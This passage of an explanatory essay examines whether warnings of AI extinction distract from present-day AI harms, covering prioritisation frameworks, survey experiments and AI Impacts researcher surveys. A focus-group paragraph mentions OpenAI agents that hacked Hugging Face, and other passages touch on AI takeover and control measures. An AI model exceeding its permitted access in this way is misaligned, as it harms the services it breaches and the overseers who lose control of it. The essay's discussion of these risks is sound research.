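All four effects involve companies or politicians with something to gain. Distraction could also happen without anyone's self-interest, because people have limited time. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made this argument in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject raised by a few prominent people can come to occupy everybody. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so an author on this side of the dispute has a stake in it too.

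Richards and colleagues also expect some rules meant to reduce existential risk to conflict with efforts to address other problems. A limit on releasing open models makes sense to someone who fears an AI spreading across networks beyond human control, but it could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. If researchers had to answer questionnaires about whether their work adds to existential risk, they might spend less time asking whether the work is reproducible or reinforces social bias. These conflicts come from how particular rules are designed, and some rules avoid them. Richards and colleagues think, for example, that everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

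Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour that a legislator spends on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. It also has to be true that work on present-day harms reduces the risk of extinction. For example, they argue that teaching people to resist phishing and AI-written falsehoods should also make it harder for a superintelligent system to persuade them to build power plants or deploy weapons on its behalf.

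Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general version of the argument. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, malicious or foolish at some point, and that society already has reasons to reduce those failings, so it need not spend much on takeover scenarios. This resembles the point Lazar and colleagues made about people misusing AI before any machine goes rogue. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Training that helps people resist phishing by human scammers might also fail against a far more persuasive machine.

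Worry about one danger of a technology might increase worry about its other dangers rather than distract from them. Someone who hears that AI companies could lose control of their products may begin to doubt the companies in general and ask how those products are used in hospitals and job interviews. Swoboda and colleagues find this plausible because many routes could lead to a disaster on that scale. Richards and colleagues concede that discussion of rogue AI draws attention to AI safety, but they fear that using such an emotive subject could backfire.

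The attention might also come from subjects outside AI. Richards and colleagues list climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among those that could lose out. In that case, present-day harms from AI would not necessarily lose attention.

Warnings about extinction can affect individuals and institutions differently. A reader can start worrying about extinction and still worry about bias, and researchers have since tested this in survey experiments. A legislative committee with ten days of hearings cannot easily add another, so the warnings could displace a hearing on biased software even if they made every citizen more concerned about the problem.

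### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To decide which problems should come first when resources are limited, many people in the AI safety community use a method from effective altruism, the movement that Müller and Spielkamp accused of false precision. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, explains the method in detail in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It developed the method from one by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

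The aim is to estimate how much good an extra dollar, or an extra year of somebody's work, would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three factors and multiplies them:

*value per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase per extra dollar)*

Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from one extra dollar, which is larger when a field has little money. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

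Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor will probably find less to do there. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of a field's resources solves about the same share of the problem, whether the doubling costs a million dollars or a billion.

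The following example uses invented numbers. Field A receives $100 million a year and Field B receives $10 billion, and a donor offers each another $1 million. Solving 1% of either field's problem does 1,000 units of good.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Current annual spending | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Equal tractability: share solved by a 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.1% |
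| Good done by the extra $1 million | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Field A 100 times less tractable: share solved by a 1% increase | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 1 unit |

If the two fields are equally tractable, the donation does a hundred times more good in Field A, because the percentage increase in the budget is a hundred times larger there. If Field A's problem is a hundred times less tractable, the advantage disappears. A donor therefore can't decide whether to fund a field from its neglectedness alone.

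80,000 Hours does the same calculation with points, giving two points for each factor of ten so that it can add the scores. Field A would score 6 for neglectedness and Field B would score 2. Field B would make up the four-point difference if doubling its resources solved 10% of its problem and doubling Field A's solved 0.1%. In 2016 this scoring put risks from AI more than a thousand times ahead of health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The result depended on 80,000 Hours' baseline assumptions, which readers could change in a quiz.

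80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, first published as *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), argues that work on AI risk is "neglected and tractable". 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. It now estimates that a few thousand work on major AI risks, though not all of them on loss of control. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, has about 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

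By 80,000 Hours' own formula, this growth has reduced the field's neglectedness by a factor of roughly ten. If the problem's scale and tractability have not changed, one more person now adds about a tenth as much as in 2022.

To show that the problem is tractable, Fenwick and Qureshi list methods that people are already developing. Some are technical, such as examining a model's internal workings, monitoring its reasoning and confining it to a restricted environment. Others are legal or political, such as outside audits, liability for developers and treaties. But they also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which most respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, although 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

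Fenwick and Qureshi argue that more people should work on the risk even if success is unlikely. They write that someone would have to think the risk extremely difficult to reduce before preferring to do nothing about it. But under the formula, the work should be compared with what the same people could achieve on something else, not with doing nothing.

### Disagreements about the numbers

The computer scientist Deborah Raji complained in June 2023 that a science-fiction story was distracting people from tractable areas they could start working on that day. Raji and 80,000 Hours may mean different things by "tractable". In ordinary speech, a problem is tractable if a given effort would achieve a lot. In 80,000 Hours' formula, tractability is progress per percentage increase in resources, so working out what a given effort would achieve also requires knowing the size of the field. Someone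 who already knows what a million dollars would do about wrongful arrests doesn't need to work out how neglected the problem is.

Many present-day harms look more tractable in the ordinary sense. Researchers have documented them, and people can often check whether a remedy works. For example, a city that stops using a faulty facial recognition system can count wrongful arrests before and after. Researchers can't directly measure whether a safety technique has prevented extinction, so they have to use substitutes, such as how often a model deceives its testers.

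Some present-day harms may be neglected too. Fenwick and Qureshi compare AI safety with environmental protection as a whole, but a critic concerned about the people who label data would want to compare it with work on their pay and conditions, which could be a much smaller field. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", and a motivated person could change a problem's score by redefining it.

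80,000 Hours also cautions that neglect counts in a problem's favour only when others are neglecting it "for bad reasons". Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for instance, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Richards and colleagues could say that governments neglected AI takeover for the good reason that it is unlikely. 80,000 Hours thinks society undervalues future generations, which would be a bad reason for neglect. But society could also undervalue data workers, since most people who use a chatbot probably give little thought to those who filtered its training data. Grant records can show how much money each field has, but not whether the reasons for neglect are good.

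AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models obey instructions, so they may solve part of the control problem without help from donors. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this "indirect effort" out of its neglectedness score and adjusts the tractability score instead, because extra money will achieve less if companies have already tried the promising ideas. A count of people at organisations devoted to AI safety also omits this effort, so it can overstate how much newcomers could contribute.

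The largest disagreements are about scale. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by effects on future generations, though it invites readers with other values to use a different definition. A longtermist will therefore score extinction much higher than someone who counts only people now alive. Both also have to estimate how likely extinction is.

In 80,000 Hours' scoring, identifying every dangerous asteroid gets 4 points for scale, while eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics gets 16, a millionfold difference. Richards and colleagues also discuss asteroids, arguing that society rightly spends little on a known existential risk when its probability is low. The two sides agree about asteroids and about the need to consider probability, but they disagree about how probable an AI catastrophe is, and there is no record of past cases to settle the question.

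The highest estimate PauseAI reports, 97%, is almost fifty times the lowest. Fenwick and Qureshi cite Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. The gap between 1% and 97% affects the result about as much as the hundredfold difference in neglectedness in the example above.

### Low probabilities and large disasters

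Huw Price, who had criticised *Nature*'s editorial with Matthew Connelly, developed that argument into a general principle in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather made launching too dangerous. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

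Price suggests a safety standard for AI at least as strict as commercial aviation's, because eight billion lives are at stake. He puts the aviation standard at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls the comparison very crude, and it is hard to apply because the aviation figure is a rate per flight and nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a flight. The equivalent could be one training run or ten years of using a model.

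Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room. Critics who believe the warnings displace help for people already suffering would say that a false alarm about AI does more harm than an unnecessary medical test.

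One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risk often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Another objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price thinks this worry is reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

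Richards and colleagues make a related objection, comparing fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs everything else. This is a good objection to a calculation that uses infinity, but a finite calculation, such as one using PauseAI's 14%, can still give a very large number of expected deaths among people now alive.

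People can use the principle to decide which risks to take seriously, but not how to divide a budget among them. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, so they could accept the principle and still refuse to make extinction a global priority. Price himself recommends that one community work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because separate specialists might waste limited resources.

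Other critics accept that the risk is real but think it can wait. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advises policymakers with limited resources to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, and to prepare for existential risk as AI approaches general human ability. This advice depended on having plenty of time. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so the same reasoning favours preparing for existential risk sooner.

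### Present-day harms as a route to catastrophe

Most of these arguments treat present-day harms and existential risk as separate problems competing for the same resources. Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from many AI systems build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

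Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 scenario that doesn't require a superintelligent system. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household smart devices to steal people's identities, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, and riots break out among people who have lost trust in institutions and information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

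Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made a similar argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An existential risk factor may not destroy humanity on its own, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is a common example, because it could lead states to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. They argue that a race to develop AI, even of existing kinds, could also be a risk factor by discouraging international cooperation and safety precautions.

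A plausible story does not show that such a collapse is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. But the world economy recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become permanent. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis further. Swoboda and colleagues, who define existential risk mainly as extinction, would also need an explanation of how a collapse kills everyone.

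If the accumulative hypothesis is right, people who fight disinformation or insecure software are already reducing existential risk. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems, and regulators in each sector who share information about how smaller failures add up. Financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system in a similar way. Legislators would still have to divide their time, but some work would serve both communities.

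A campaigner who adopted the accumulative hypothesis could still ignore some of the people the critics want to protect. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and the 2040 scenario includes neither underpaid data workers nor water shortages near data centres.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging organisation Signal, argued for prioritising present-day harms without claiming that they could end civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. When Fast Company Middle East asked about this, Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were existential. Whittaker was using "existential" to mean a threat to the people harmed, which can be urgent even if everyone else is safe.

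## Experiments on how extinction warnings affect readers

If extinction warnings distract readers from present-day harms, people who have just read that AI could end humanity should worry less about biased software or lost jobs than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025).

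### Three experiments with headlines

The experiments took place online in 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The two researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

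One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

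Participants in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm was less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if taken literally, because extinction would be far worse than job loss. Some participants may not have pictured extinction when they answered, which is a reason for caution about every result on impact.

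Hoes and Gilardi report the effect of the headlines as regression coefficients. Each coefficient is roughly the average rating among people who read the extinction headlines minus the average among people who read none. A coefficient of 0.28 means that the headline readers' average was about 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. An adjusted p-value is raised to account for this.

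| What people rated after reading extinction headlines | Study and scale | Coefficient | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability: existential risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
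| Capability: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

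The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, so participants were paying attention. If the headlines had distracted them from immediate risks, the coefficients for those risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the increase in Study 1 remains significant at the 0.05 level after adjustment.

The exception is the impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. One might most expect a distraction effect on this measure, because a biased hiring program can seem trivial compared with human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold for significance. If the fall was real, it was not negligible, since it was larger than the 0.31-point rise in AI's perceived capability for catastrophe on the ten-point scale.

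Study 3 did not replicate the 0.42-point fall found in Study 2. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall that large hard to believe but does not rule out one of up to about 0.2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference could have affected the answers, as could chance. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which fits these results better than the flat denial in their title.

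The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further than the paper's title. It calls the finding "rather definitive" and adds that information about extinction seems to increase concern about immediate harms. After adjustment, the evidence for that increase is strong only in Study 1, on the question the researchers came to distrust.

The same post quotes a response from Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself in 2023. Narayanan said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the article appeared. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby on public policy. He thought events had not confirmed the second worry either.

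### What a rating scale leaves out

Participants rated each risk on a separate scale, so they could rate every risk highly, but legislators and editors often have to choose among risks. The control group read nothing about AI, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story may replace one about wrongful arrests. Readers could then miss learning about the arrests, even if the extinction story itself did no harm.

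Participants' exposure was also brief, since they read five headlines once and then gave their opinions. The public has seen such headlines for years, and campaigners' websites contain long essays and appeals to act. Over that time, a small effect might build up, or people might stop noticing the warnings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

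Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, legislators or funders at work. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around social, political, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) weigh the experiments against this argument and call the question contested. They think the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis about individuals, but leave open the effects on funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting.

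### Longer texts and a live talk

Most later experiments have addressed related questions, but some gave people much more to read than a handful of headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views before and after reading the "Doomsday packet", which contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms of AI.

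Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more probable if views shifted than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for a drop in people's opinion of AI's overall effect on society, and about 37 for a drop in their confidence that testing can make AI safe. The result on testing is less secure, because the before and after questions differed and everyone received them in the same order.

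More surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI, and it favoured no change, by a factor of seven, in whether they expected AI to match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts. The second result is some evidence against the concern that talk of doom makes people forget about jobs, but it is limited because participants were predicting what AI will do, not rating how much unemployment would matter. The packet also mixed extinction with other harms, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of extinction warnings.

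The darker view of AI's overall effect fits the idea, which Swoboda and colleagues found plausible, that alarm about one danger may spread to others. But Hou and colleagues did not ask about harms such as bias or surveillance.

Their main experiment, with 718 other participants, is relevant to the complaint by Gebru and her co-authors that describing software as a mind leads people to misplace trust and blame. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of articles on language models and recommendation systems, one with humanlike wording and one without. The humanlike wording did not clearly change whom readers held responsible, how they judged safety tests or how much they feared losing control. People who read the Doomsday packet did not shift blame away from developers either, although they later described a chatbot in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues caution that such language could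 still have an effect if repeated over years.

Newcomers to the subject appear easier to persuade than experts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about his book and answered objections. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

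This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. They did not ask about present-day harms, so the survey cannot show whether concern about those harms fell. The experts' reluctance does match the results of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, but not by enough to rule out chance.

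### Warnings that do not make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings about AI would make people most likely to take a step such as writing to a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

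The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, MaxDiff prevents people from rating every message highly.

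Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The success of the weapons messages counts somewhat against the idea that people ignore catastrophes as such. Perhaps people respond better when they can picture how a catastrophe would happen.

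Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could lower the theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality did so poorly that the average would have been about zero without it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The theme that wins a message test may therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score implies.

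Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand rules that would reduce that risk. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations says that mobilising people around everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

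This gives them no obvious reason to disparage extinction messages, which many of their allies use. But a weak score for those messages supports the strategy they recommend. They hope that anger about, say, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, outside audits and liability for developers, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They worry that lawmakers might stop at "shallow" measures such as age limits on chatbots. An age limit might satisfy parents who are concerned only about chatbots.

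The MaxDiff result seems at first to conflict with an earlier experiment. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The frightening one raised support for a six-month pause in development the most, and it increased the share of people who gave existential risk the highest possible rating from 2% to 9%. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

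The results differ because the studies made different comparisons. Johanna found that warnings of catastrophe helped compared with no message, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that they did worse than warnings about jobs and children. A MaxDiff test ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all six would have persuaded people on their own.

A poor score also does not mean that the message distracts people. A message mobilises people if it makes them do something they would not otherwise have done, and it distracts them if it reduces their concern about, or action on, something else. Someone can read that AI may kill everybody, be unmoved, and worry about redundancy as much as before. A warning that leaves people unmoved is unlikely to reduce their other worries. It could still waste an opportunity if a newspaper or campaign ran it in place of a warning about jobs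 that would have moved people to act. That would set back the campaign against present-day harms without changing what readers care about, and neither the MaxDiff test nor the headline experiments measured this effect.

People also often fail to act on their beliefs about lesser dangers. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, parents who learned that unrestricted AI tools might erode children's quantitative skills changed their minds about the tools and became more supportive of collective restrictions, but their own demand for the tools barely changed. Extinction is an extreme case. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27% of American voters thought extinction by AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

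Optimistic messages about AI may reduce concern about present-day harms more than extinction warnings do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. Critics have claimed that extinction warnings have a similar effect.

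### Making the danger concrete

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies operate in the case of AI.

Research on a different subject gives some support to the third explanation. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading a standard vignette, this made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Policy views shifted by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding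 and 0.54 for cybersecurity. A personal story can therefore make a remote danger feel closer, but its effect on policy views varies by topic.

Real events may make warnings about AI more believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests in which focus group participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first script, tested in late July, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and fears they had dismissed as science fiction now seemed plausible.

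These groups were small and had no control condition, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the hacking story. The firm was also plainly looking for arguments for safety rules, since it calls the optimistic script it tested the "opposition". Still, Trippenbach and colleagues did their survey nine months before the incident, when campaigners had no comparable case to cite, so extinction messages might score better now.

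The most persuasive script opened with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy before turning to the Hugging Face hack and future catastrophes. In the first round, participants had supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who followed this advice would start with several of the subjects that critics say the campaign websites neglect, though not with the people who label the data.

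## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

To show that experts share their fear, campaigners usually cite a survey of AI researchers. Most of their figures come from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project has ties to the AI safety community. For example, Jan Brauner, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement.

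### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the four surveys, conducted in October 2023. The researchers emailed every author they could reach who had published at five leading conferences or in a leading journal. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

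Nearly all respondents answered two kinds of question about disaster. In the first, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second question had three wordings, and each respondent saw one at random.

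| Question in 2023 | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Nearly everyone | 5% |
| Probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | About half (1,321 people) | 5% |
| Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | About a quarter | 10% |
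| Probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |

As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains, a median of 5% means that the middle answer was a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect a disaster. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% on the "extremely bad" question to 51% on the question about losing control.

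The median probability given for extinction through losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, although the second includes the first and so must be at least as probable. Different people answered the two questions, and people tend to choose round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. Setting a limit of 100 years didn't lower the median. Few respondents can have worked out their answers beforehand.

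Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. DailyAI reported that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to defend, since jobs are made up of tasks.

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites the survey to argue that researchers with no stake in the large companies are worried too. By his account, over half of the respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. About 70% had wanted that in 2023, so opinion had hardly changed. How the extinction figure compares with 2023 depends on the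 question's wording, because that year the share exceeded half only on the question about losing control.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction comes from the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, while 25% gave it no chance. Grace also added two questions that year about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% for this happening because of AI in general and 10% for it happening because of human inability to control AI.

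In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which their organisation also published. They said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct from our inability to control AI. Their claim follows the wording of the survey question about losing control, which 162 people answered. The median answer was 10%, so about 80 of them gave 10% or more.

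Harris and Raskin had presented those answers as the opinion of half of all AI researchers. They also left out disempowerment, which a respondent might have thought far more likely than extinction, and did not mention the lower median for AI in general. In a New York Times essay that month, written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they included disempowerment but said that over 700 people had been asked, which was roughly the size of the whole survey.

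Although only 162 people answered the question, Grace had chosen at random who saw each question, so their answers estimate the views of all 738 respondents to within about eight percentage points. They are much weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, since most of the people invited did not reply. The claim gained stronger support in 2023, when about four times as many people answered the same question and 51% of them gave at least 10%. A careful campaigner could say that between two-fifths and a half of the AI authors who replied in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power.

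PauseAI's comparison with an aeroplane uses a different figure, 14%, which matches the average probability that the 2022 respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. A minority of very high answers can raise an average, and the median for the same question was 5%. People who hear that engineers give a plane a 14% chance of crashing will probably assume that the engineers agree on that figure, but a quarter of the researchers answered zero.

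*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview paper on AI dangers, reports a similar number, a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, and cites Wikipedia and PauseAI rather than the survey itself. The survey question was again about extinction or disempowerment. Only about a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered it, and their median answer was 5%.

### Who replies

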